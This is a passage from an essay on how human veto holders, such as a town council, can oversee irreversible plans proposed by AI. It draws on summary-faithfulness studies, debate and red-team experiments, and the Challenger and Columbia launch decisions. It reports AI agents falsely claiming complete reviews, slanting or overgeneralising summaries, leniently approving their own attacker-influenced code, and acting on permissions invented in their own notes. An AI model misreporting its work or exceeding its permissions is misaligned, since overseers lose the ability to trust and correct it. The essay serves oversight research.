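FaithDetector needs the complete report, plus the conversation and tool records that preceded it. For a reservoir plan, similar software could check whether the AI had surveyed the 11 wells it reported surveying, but not whether those wells would still hold water after the flooding.

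Other automated checks have done much worse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, had a language model judge whether agents' logs supported the claims in their reports, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 29 of the 36 claims that were supported according to the hand check, but also 37 of the 63 that were not. Acceptance therefore raised the odds that a claim was supported by a factor of only about 1.4. These were harder cases, though, which simple matching rules had failed to settle.

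### What AI summaries leave out

A summary can mislead without containing a false sentence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the reports in SWE-chat referred to only 9.4% of the agents' actions, which isn't surprising, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. More worryingly, a report tended to match the log when the agent had followed its stated plan, but to resemble the abandoned plan when the agent had departed from it. The comparison is rough because it used only broad types of action, such as reading or editing a file. But it suggests that a council approving a project in stages could receive progress reports that look most like the approved plan when the work has strayed from it.

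Agents also leave out how little they have read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 AI models to review sets of files short enough to read in full. The tasks included checking mathematical proofs and auditing the security of a billing service. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as opening a file.

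| What the agent did after an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to have reviewed everything | 409 | 52.8% |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

The instructions asked the agents to explain how they scoped their reviews. Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

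Summaries can also stretch a finding beyond the cases it came from. In the reservoir example, a summary might turn "water levels held steady in three wells" into "the town's wells are safe". *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with human-written summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*. The AI summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion. The models tested included GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT-4o, which are now old, and newer models may overgeneralise less.

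### How a summary affects its reader

A slanted summary can influence people even when they have the full range of evidence in front of them. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone assigned the same topic saw the same 12 results, of which four were favourable, four unfavourable and four neutral. Some also saw a 100-word AI summary of those results that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

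The summary added no information, but it moved attitudes about 0.4 points towards its slant on a six-point scale. Xu and colleagues had preregistered this prediction. A summary at the top of the page moved attitudes more than a summary in the middle did, though its position had no detectable effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Participants could not open the results, and typically finished the study in under five minutes.

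*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters if people read an AI summary before or after the reviews. In the preregistered experiment, 278 people rated four products after reading a description. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. Everyone rated the products again after the summary and after the reviews. The summaries and reviews could each be positive or negative, so they sometimes conflicted.

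On a five-point scale, the AI summary moved people's attitudes about 0.9 points in its direction when they read it first, but only about 0.4 points when they had already read the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. People also underestimated the summary. It was more influential than the reviews nearly twice as often as participants ranked it more helpful.

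A person can read four product reviews in a minute or two, but a council cannot read a whole dossier before its summary. Members could first read a few of the original records, chosen at random or by their engineers. That might reduce the summary's influence on them, although a few records may reveal less about a reservoir than four reviews do about a dog leash.

### Whether the proposer knows its plan best

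A reasonable argument for letting the proposer write something is that it may know which alternatives it rejected, which assumptions it made and which steps it nearly left out. Another author might have to reconstruct this from thousands of log entries, and the logs may not record all of it.

The closest test concerns explanations of single answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked AI models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted how each one would answer for a slightly different patient. When they could read the model's explanation of its original answer, they made 11% to 37% fewer prediction errors, depending on the model.

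Mayne and colleagues then replaced these explanations with ones by unrelated models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For example, Claude 4.5 models' own explanations eliminated 30.2% of the errors, and the replacements eliminated 28.0%. Across the five model families, the replacements provided 88% to 95% of the benefit of the models' own explanations.

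Some of the models' explanations were badly misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. None of the models had an obvious reason to mislead, unlike a proposer seeking approval.

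The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that other evidence on whether models have special knowledge of themselves is mixed. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models trained to explain themselves did better than other models, including more capable ones. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that a model trained on data about its own behaviour predicted that behaviour no better than a different model trained on the same data. If the second result holds more widely, a proposer's advantage comes mostly from having seen the records, and an outsider with the same records could do as well.

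AI models also judge their own work leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate code and other actions either in the conversation where they had just produced them or in a fresh one. In a fresh conversation, models rated a correct piece of code above an incorrect one 99% of the time, compared with 89% when they rated code in the same response that produced it. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's hidden instructions if they judged it as their own earlier work.

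The bias arose mainly when the work appeared on the model's own side of the conversation. Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. A veto holder who has access to only one model can therefore reduce this bias by having a new session of that model write the summary from the records. But Khullar and colleagues tested ratings, and the bias may differ in summaries.

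### Four rules for authorship

The veto holder could let the proposer write the summary freely, require the proposer to cite a source record for every sentence, have an independent author write it, or ask for two rival summaries.

| Who writes | Guards against | Costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Outsiders misunderstanding the plan | Almost nothing | Overstated success, missing facts, slanted emphasis |
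| Proposer, with records | Claims without any support | Staff time to open each record | The record is real but proves less than the sentence claims |
| Independent author | The proposer's choice of facts and emphasis | Time, and access to all the records | Misunderstandings, unread files, errors shared with the proposer |
| Two rivals | Omissions that one author would notice in the other's work | More reading, and more refusals of good plans | Both authors rely on the same faulty records |

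Suppose the AI has simulated three of the town's 11 wells in a wet year and found no change in their water levels. If it writes the summary freely, it may report that the reservoir will not affect the wells. People with an interest in approval also make claims that go beyond their evidence, as in drug sponsors' trial documents and the 2002 white paper on Iraq's weapons.

If the AI has to attach a source record, it can attach the simulation. An engineer who opens the record will see that it covers only three wells. A council member who sees only the link may find the claim more convincing because of it, like the physicians who usually followed wrong advice when a citation seemed to support it. Requiring records therefore helps only if somebody opens them and checks whether they establish the whole claim. Even that check will not reveal a risk that the summary never mentions.

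An independent author who starts from the records can notice that eight wells are missing. The stated consequences in the approval experiment also came from records. But if the proposer chooses which records the author receives, the author may never learn that those wells exist. An AI author may also not read everything it receives, as Smyth and colleagues' agents often didn't. The council should therefore ask for a log of what the author opened and have somebody compare it with the full list of files.

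A similar model may also make the same mistakes as the proposer, just as related AI systems all missed the error in a repaired proof. Two reviewers that each miss 13 in 100 false claims, as FaithDetector did, will both miss fewer than two on average if their mistakes are independent, but all 13 if they miss the same claims. A model from another developer may do better than a copy of the proposer, but it may have the same misconceptions from its training data, for example about how water moves through rock.

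The council can measure this overlap by planting false claims in a practice dossier and seeing which ones each model misses. If two models mostly miss the same claims, a clean review from the second adds little assurance, and the council would do better to pay an engineer to write the summary. People misread records too, but they are less likely to make the same mistakes as the AI.

Rival summaries are useful when each author has a reason to include what the other leaves out. Disagreement may also make readers more cautious. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 89.3% of people felt they had enough information when the AI summary and the reviews agreed, compared with 80.6% when they conflicted. That is a small drop for two sources that flatly contradicted each other. A list of the points on which the summaries differ, with the relevant records attached, would help keep the council from just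 siding with the better writer. Half the members should read one summary first and half the other, since the order may affect their views.

For most irreversible plans, it is probably best for an independent author to write the main summary and the proposer to submit a separate statement. The statement should explain the plan, list its assumptions, correct any errors in the summary, and cite a source record for each factual claim. Members should read it after the summary, so that they get most of what the proposer knows but start from an independent account. This arrangement takes longer than using the proposer's own summary, and no experiment has tested it. For a small plan that is easy to reverse, the proposer's summary with a few spot checks may be enough.

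The proposer should not write the record of what the veto holder has approved. Long-running agents often summarise their earlier work and continue from the summary. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested this with small AI models on tasks where a separate ledger recorded what the agent was allowed to do. In one set of 2,138 summaries, at least 15 included a permission the agent didn't have. In one case, a manager had approved a renaming and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary recorded it as a conditional approval. The agent went ahead with the renaming in two of four reruns, and in none of the four when Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral text.

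Across 120 reruns of such cases, replacing the false permissions reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7. In a later set of 48, they fell only from 17 to 11. Chu had not planned the larger comparison in advance, and more capable models may make this mistake less often. But the precaution takes little work. The council's clerk can write down exactly what the council approved, including any conditions or withdrawals, and the AI can work from that text instead of its own notes.

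## Experiments with opposing advocates and red teams

An independent summary can be accurate even if nobody has seriously tried to show that the plan is bad. Courts deal with this by hearing both sides. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei similarly proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person who knows less than either decides which is right. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one.

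Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser. In a consultancy, they take a question with two possible answers and assign the adviser one to defend, which is wrong about half the time. The judge questions the adviser for a few rounds and then picks an answer. In a debate, two equally capable advisers defend opposite answers. Each writes an argument, reads the other's and replies, and after a few rounds the judge picks. A veto holder who hears only from the proposer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy, and adding a red-team briefing brings the decision closer to a debate.

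### Debates about unfamiliar facts

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested these and related set-ups on 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. Each pair had one true statement and one false one. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. About half the judges began with a mistaken general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

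Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements in three turns of up to 100 words, each writing without seeing the other's current turn. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

| Set-up | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

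The gain from debate is unlikely to be chance, but it is less impressive than it looks. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that only made people doubt their mistaken beliefs would also have raised their score. The group started ten points behind the consultancy group and finished nine points ahead, so comparing gains makes debate look better than comparing final scores. The voting figures combine answers that judges gave individually. When groups of judges talked to each other after a debate, their accuracy barely changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

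Judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. After a debate, 61.3% of all judges were right, compared with 75% of the roughly one quarter who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100.

### What one adviser can do to a judge

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that researchers had checked against scientific papers. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. The participants made 448 judgements after debates and 448 after consultancies. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

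Consultants swayed many judges in both directions, which the average doesn't show. Of the judges who started out wrong and heard a consultant argue for the truth, 74.7% ended up right, but only 49.3% of those who started out right stayed right after a consultant argued for the falsehood. After a consultancy, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% among judges with mainstream views and rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among the sceptics.

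A veto holder needs to know how strongly their own agreement with a lone adviser indicates that the adviser is right. In Rahman and colleagues' results, judges sided with the consultant in about 183 of the 218 sessions in which it was right (84%) and 144 of the 230 in which it was wrong (63%). Agreement therefore multiplied the odds that the consultant was right by 1.3. In the running example, that would raise a 0.9 chance that the plan is good to 0.92, still far below the 0.99 that approval requires.

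The judges' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between how sure people say they are and whether they are right, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after a consultancy, which is worse than always saying 50%, and 0.231 after a debate.

### Evidence that the judge cannot see

Earlier experiments got both better and worse results than these, depending largely on who could see the evidence. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues gave human debaters a long story that the judge could not read. The debaters could show the judge quotations, which software verified. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and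 74% after consultancies. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in a similar set-up, and human judges were right 88% of the time.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried a wider range of tasks, using weaker AI models as judges. When the judge already had all the debaters' evidence, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. If only the debaters can read a story, each side can reveal the passages that hurt the other's case, so the judge learns more. Without hidden evidence, the judge mostly gets two interpretations of what they already had. Rahman and colleagues' debaters had sources to cite and Carro and colleagues' did not, which may partly explain why the COVID-19 judges did better, although the questions also differed.

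A town council deciding on a reservoir is somewhere in between. It may have the right to see every survey and simulation, but no member will read thousands of pages, so most of the evidence is hidden in practice. A red team that has read the records can do what the debaters did with the story, but one that has seen only the proposer's case can do little more than reinterpret that case.

### How far a verdict moves the odds

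If judges are equally accurate on good and bad plans, a verdict for a plan multiplies the odds that it is good by the judges' accuracy divided by their error rate. The table applies this to a plan that starts with a 0.9 chance of being good.

| Judges | Accuracy | Factor | Chance the plan is good after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 57.6% | 1.4 | 0.924 |
| Carro and colleagues, weighted vote | 65.3% | 1.9 | 0.944 |
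| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 70.1% | 2.3 | 0.955 |
| Carro and colleagues, most confident judges | 75.0% | 3.0 | 0.964 |
| Michael and colleagues, hidden story | 84% | 5.3 | 0.979 |
| Khan and colleagues, hidden story | 88% | 7.3 | 0.985 |

None of them reaches 0.99, which would require judges to be right about 92% of the time. Adding judges may not be enough, because judges who hear the same debate will all miss a fault that neither side raises, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If their mistakes were independent, three judges who were each right 70% of the time would, if unanimous, multiply the odds by nearly 13.

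These judges were members of the public who spent minutes on each question. A council with engineers and several weeks should do better, but its question would also be harder than deciding which of two short statements is true.

### AI judges

Replacing the human judge with an AI weaker than the debaters doesn't reliably help. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could have been chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts from training, so a debate could add little and might mislead them.

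Panels of AI judges did no better with seven members than with three. In three-judge panels made of copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave in 25.8% of the time when they were right and 17.7% of the time when they were wrong. In panels that mixed different models and personas, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were wrong. Requiring a unanimous answer also made panels of copies less accurate. The panels of copies were following the majority more than the argument, so agreement among several copies of one model should count for little more than the judgment of one copy.

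### When the proposer is usually right

Judges in these experiments expected the adviser to be wrong half the time, whereas the veto holder in the running example expects nine good plans in ten, which makes deferring tempting. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a situation closer to the veto holder's. They told 192 people that an AI was usually but not always right, and gave each person four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI's own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

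People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after questioning the AI. Accepting its answer every time would have made them right 75% of the time. Half the participants first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers, and they were no more accurate overall than the other half. They were more accurate when the AI was wrong, and in general they moved less towards its answer. Recchia and colleagues had not planned to compare accuracy on questions the AI got wrong, so that result is tentative.

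It is still the right lead for an irreversible plan, because averaging over all the questions gives most weight to the common case in which the AI is right, while the veto holder's largest losses come from the rare case in which it is wrong. In a second study by the same team, people who did their own online research became more confident in an AI's answers even when the answers were wrong. So giving council members time to look things up is a poor substitute for having somebody whose job is to argue the other side.

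### Assigned and sincere dissent

Organisations had people argue against plans long before AI could. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) combined the results of laboratory experiments on two methods. A devil's advocate attacks the assumptions behind an expert's recommendation. In dialectical inquiry, somebody also builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions. People made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with the expert's recommendation alone, but dialectical inquiry had no consistent advantage over the recommendation alone.

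An assigned critic may still be less effective than a sincere one. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, compared groups with a sincere dissenter to groups in which someone played the part. They tried three versions of the role, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissent led to more and better ideas than any of the three. One plausible reason is that people dismiss an objection more easily if they think the person raising it is acting.

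A devil's advocate is better than nobody, and a sincere dissenter is probably better still. Both results come from laboratory groups, and Nemeth and colleagues measured the solutions people came up with, not whether they would have refused a bad plan. Something similar may apply to AI critics. Carro and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), whose title gives the finding.

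A council can act on this with little effort by asking who already doubts the plan. If one of its engineers thinks the reservoir will dry out the wells, that engineer should be on the red team. If nobody has doubts, the council should still appoint a devil's advocate.

### The review before the bin Laden raid

In the spring of 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to send special forces into a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where the CIA thought Osama bin Laden might be living. Shortly before the decision, the National Counterterrorism Center had a small red team review the evidence again and look for other explanations. The team's lowest estimate of the chance that bin Laden was there was around 40%.

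Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, report that in spring 2011 Obama's officials discussed estimates of the chance that bin Laden was in the compound, ranging from 30% or 40% up to 95%. Obama found the discussion confusing, treated the odds as roughly even, and ordered the raid. Bin Laden was there, but that doesn't show whose estimate was best, since something with a 40% chance still happens four times in ten.

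Even odds were enough because Obama evidently thought that success would gain at least about as much as failure would lose. They would be far too low for a plan that would gain 1 if it succeeded and lose 99 if it failed. A veto holder would still face the same problem of what to do with a range of estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that anyone can condense a range of probabilities into a single figure without changing what it implies, and that statements of confidence are most useful when they indicate how far new information might move the estimate.

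The arithmetic of the running example supports them. Approving is worth 100p − 99, where p is the chance that the plan is good. Because this is linear in p, only the average estimate matters for an immediate yes or no. Suppose three reviewers put the chance that the reservoir plan is good at 0.999, 0.995 and 0.9, and the council trusts them equally. The average is about 0.965, so approving is worth about −2.5 and the council should refuse.

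A majority vote, by contrast, would approve the plan, because two of the three reviewers are above the 0.99 threshold. Taking the middle estimate would approve it too. When a mistake is this harmful, one reviewer's serious doubt can outweigh two others' near-certainty, but a vote ignores how serious the doubt is. The council should therefore ask each reviewer for an estimate and a reason before the reviewers talk to each other. If the sceptic is worried about the wells and a pumping test would settle the question, the council also knows to run that test while it waits.

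### Asking an AI whether a proposal is sound

It would help if an AI could read the plan and the objections and judge which were stronger. The closest evidence is about research proposals, which, like plans, someone has to judge before seeing any results.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs, and compared the choices with those of experienced researchers. In August 2026 the best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed 77% of the time. Each model's score had a margin of error of about ten points, and almost all the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Fable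 5 scored only 48% when run at low effort instead of its maximum.

The human labels are less reliable than the 77% figure suggests. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed about 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements they had discussed with a colleague and felt strongly about, and Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs with a clear gap in scores. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had the resources to form a considered opinion. But some of the models' failures were more basic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability that a model gave to its preferred one by up to 25 percentage points.

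A veto holder usually has one plan to judge instead of two to compare. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge single proposals, using 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference papers with the results removed. They used reviewers' scores to label each proposal as sound or weak. On average, 12 models passed 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the weak ones, so a pass multiplied the odds that a proposal was sound by 1.2. When told to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, the models passed 36.2% of the sound proposals and 19.9% of the weak ones, which raised that factor only to 1.8. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal under this instruction.

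Those models are older than the current ones. Some of the labels may also be unfair, because reviewers had seen the full papers. Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results, and the models still passed 64.8% of those the researchers thought unsound. The large effect of one instruction is a more lasting worry. The proposer should not write the prompt, because whoever writes it can largely decide how often the AI approves a proposal.

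An AI on the red team can suggest faults and ways to test for them instead of giving a verdict. If it suggests that the reservoir's clay lining will crack, an engineer can check that against the soil samples without relying on the AI's judgement.

### A specification for the red-team briefing

The experiments support some features of a red-team briefing directly, but most of the specification is inference.

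| Item | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The veto holder chooses and pays the red team | Untested; follows from models of interested advisers |
| Membership | At least one person who sincerely doubts the plan | Tested in laboratory groups, not on approvals |
| Records | The red team has all source records and chooses which to use | Indirect, from debates with and without hidden evidence |
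| Length | Equal limits on words and on factual claims for both sides | Used in debates, but nobody has isolated its effect |
| Order | Both sides file at the same time, then reply at the same time | Used in debates to avoid a bias that an earlier experiment found |
| Reward | Payment for faults that a third party confirms | Untested |
| Answers | The proposer answers every objection in writing | Untested |
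| Estimates | Each reviewer gives a probability before any discussion | Combining separate verdicts helped in one experiment |

The proposer should have no say in who joins the red team, and nobody on it should depend on the plan going ahead. If the red team uses an AI, it should be a different model from the proposer's, for the same reason that a different model should write the independent summary. An AI that watches the proposer's conversations for manipulation, like the warden in the persuasion experiments, can't replace the red team because it does a different job.

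An earlier experiment by Carro and colleagues found that judges can favour the second speaker, so in their next one they had both debaters write at once. A red team that replied to the proposer's finished case would have the same advantage. Some bias towards refusal would be tolerable given the stakes in the running example, but a council can avoid most of it by having both sides write an opening case from the same records, exchange cases on the same day, and then file one reply each. Half the members can read the red team's case first, and the other half the proposer's.

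Equal length is hard to define because it takes a sentence to claim that the wells are safe and may take a page to show that eight of them were never tested. Leaving quotations from source records out of the length count for both sides would help, as long as somebody checks that each quotation is accurate and in context.

A red team paid for each fault will find many small ones. Suppose the council receives 60 confirmed faults, two of which could flood a village. Its members might tire before they reach those two, much as the testers in the coding study did with their prompts. The council would do better to pay only for faults that the engineers judge serious enough to change the decision, and to add a flat fee so that the team can admit it found nothing and still be paid. Money may not make people search better anyway. Recchia and colleagues offered some participants a £6 bonus tied to how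 well they questioned the AI, and it made no detectable difference.

The proposer's written answers should go to the red team before they go to the council. The red team marks each objection as settled or still open and gives a reason, and the council reads the open ones in the red team's own words. This makes it less likely that an objection will fail to reach the person deciding, as engineers' concerns did at NASA before the Challenger launch. An AI proposer can produce a fluent answer to any objection in seconds, so an answer should count only if it comes with a source record or a change to the plan.

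If the red team finds nothing serious, that is still evidence for the plan, but its strength depends on how good the team is. Suppose the team finds a fatal fault in half of all bad plans and never reports one in a good plan. Finding nothing then doubles the odds that the plan is good, which raises the probability from 0.9 to about 0.95. The council can estimate the team's success rate by planting faults in a practice dossier. That rate would need to be about ten in eleven for finding nothing to justify approval by itself.

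A weaker red team can still justify approval when combined with other evidence. Passing the earlier test, which catches nine bad plans in ten, multiplies the odds that a plan is good by ten, just short of what approval requires. If a red team that catches half of bad plans also finds nothing wrong, the factor becomes 20 and the probability that the plan is good rises to 0.994. This holds only if the team also catches half of the bad plans that the test misses, so it should find out what the test covered and spend most of its time on what it didn't.

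## Launch decisions: Challenger, Columbia and Artemis II

A crewed launch is one of the closest historical parallels to the veto holder's decision. Once the solid boosters light, nobody can turn them off, and the official who gives final approval knows much less about each part than the engineers who built it. The NASA programme and contractors proposing the launch want the vehicle to fly. NASA has lost two crews after engineers at the agency or its contractors raised concerns that turned out to be right, and investigators published who knew what and when.

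### How NASA approves a flight

A flight readiness review is a formal meeting, usually a week or more before launch, where senior managers decide whether the vehicle, crew and ground teams are ready. Programme managers and contractors report what has changed since the last flight and which problems remain open. If they want to fly with an open problem, they need a written argument for doing so, which NASA calls a flight rationale. Those responsible for each part of the mission then sign a certificate of flight readiness.

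Under NASA's *Space Flight Program and Project Management Requirements*, a programme can't approve its own risks on its own authority. Engineering, safety and medical authorities outside its chain of command must also agree. When the risk is to people, the astronauts or their representatives must consent.

Under the same rules, anyone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or file a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take the document to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal as far as the administrator, who runs NASA. A dissenter can therefore get an objection past a manager who would rather not pass it on, but only by asking for this process.

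### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its boosters. The rubber O-rings that sealed these joints had to spring back quickly to fill a gap that opened at ignition, but rubber springs back slowly when it is cold.

Forecasters expected a much colder morning than at any earlier shuttle launch. That evening, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the boosters, held a teleconference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) later reconstructed the call from testimony and the engineers' charts. Thiokol recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), and its engineers expected them to be at about 29°F.

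The 53°F limit was the coldest joint temperature on any earlier flight, not a calculated point at which the seals would fail. That flight had also had the worst leak of soot past the seals. Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, pointed out that another flight had leaked at 75°F. He told the Rogers Commission that the existing launch rules set a limit of 31°F for the air temperature. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the commission that the data were not totally conclusive, but that some pointed in the wrong direction and the forecast was far outside their experience. NASA would not accept the 53°F limit and asked Thiokol to reassess.

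Thiokol's team left the call for about half an hour. Two of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for waiting. Then four managers made the decision without them. One told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had presented the recommendation not to launch, reversed it under pressure from both NASA and his own company, according to the Online Ethics Center, an archive of engineering cases. Thiokol returned to the call, recommended launching, and faxed NASA a signed statement.

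The commission found that the officials who gave final approval did not know about the recent O-ring problems, the written advice against launching, or the engineers' continuing opposition after their managers gave way. They also did not clearly understand a warning about ice on the launch pad from Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known everything.

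### The flights left out of the comparison

The people on the call did discuss temperature, but they compared only flights on which the O-rings had been in trouble. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights, and seven had damage to O-rings in this type of joint. The joint temperatures on those seven were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. In that list, damage looks about as likely in warm weather as in cold. Adding the 16 undamaged flights changes the picture:

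| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66 to 81°F | 19 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. Choosing the dividing line after seeing the data makes the pattern look a little stronger than it is, but anyone could have made this table that evening from existing records.

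Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, fitted a curve to all 23 flights instead of using the dividing line. They then estimated how often damage would lead to a catastrophic failure. They put the chance of losing the shuttle this way at 13% or more at 31°F, close to the conditions at launch, and at about 2% at 60°F, so waiting for warmer weather would have removed most of this risk.

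The 13% estimate is much less certain than the direction of the effect. No shuttle had flown with joints colder than 53°F, so the estimate extrapolates 22°F beyond the data. With hindsight, Dalal and colleagues also knew which of many possible causes to study.

The Challenger engineers wanted to stop the launch, but they left out the undamaged flights, the evidence that would have helped them most. A proposer with a stake in approval might leave out such evidence on purpose. Whatever the proposer's intentions, a veto holder should ask for the cases in which nothing went wrong. If an AI system reports the rock type under every dam that leaked, a town council considering its reservoir also needs the rock type under the dams that didn't.

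### Who has to prove what

Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that during the teleconference the engineers instead had to prove beyond doubt that launching was unsafe. Lund testified that he had ended up trying to prove that the booster would not work, and was unable to prove it.

Even perfect statistics would not have met that demand for proof of failure. An engineer who believed Dalal and colleagues' estimate of a 13% chance of failure would have had to tell NASA that the joints would probably hold, even though that risk of killing seven people was a strong reason to wait for a warmer day.

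Setting the burden of proof means choosing a threshold for approval. In the running example, a plan needs a 0.99 chance of being good. Suppose the veto holder instead approves every plan unless somebody shows with 95% confidence that it is bad. That rule allows any plan with more than a 0.05 chance of being good. A plan with a 0.87 chance would pass, although approving it has an expected value of 100 × 0.87 − 99 = −12.

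Mulloy had a reasonable complaint too. Thiokol was proposing a new launch limit on the eve of a launch, with data that its own representative thought inconclusive. If any late doubt could stop a flight, NASA would rarely fly. NASA could avoid this problem by deciding beforehand who must prove what. A rule that treats conditions outside the tested range as unsafe until tested would have stopped this launch without any statistics, because the expected 29°F was below the range's lower limit of 53°F. The rule would sometimes stop a safe launch as well, but following it would have delayed Challenger only briefly.

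### Columbia and the bottom of a slide

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Managers faced the main decision while the shuttle was in orbit: whether the strike was dangerous and whether to ask for pictures of the wing. They didn't get pictures. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), in the first volume of its *Report*, reproduced a slide that Boeing engineers had made during the flight. They had used a program called Crater to estimate how deeply debris would dig into the shuttle's protective tiles. The slide had a reassuring title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". At the bottom, under several levels of bullet points, the engineers gave the volume of the foam that hit Columbia as 1,920 cubic inches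 and the volume in the tests as 3, so the foam was 640 times as large as the test pieces.

The board's report included a critique of the slide by Edward Tufte, a specialist in displaying data. He observed that the title referred to the choice of model, not the predicted damage. The engineers had also used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings that ranged from a detectable effect to a difference of several hundredfold. The slide was about tiles, but the foam had hit the wing's leading edge, whose panels were made of a different material.

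The senior mission managers were told only, in a short oral summary, that there was no danger to the flight. They did not hear the engineers' doubts about the analysis. If the slide had opened with the factor of 640, whoever prepared the summary might have included that figure, because people condensing a document usually start with its headings.

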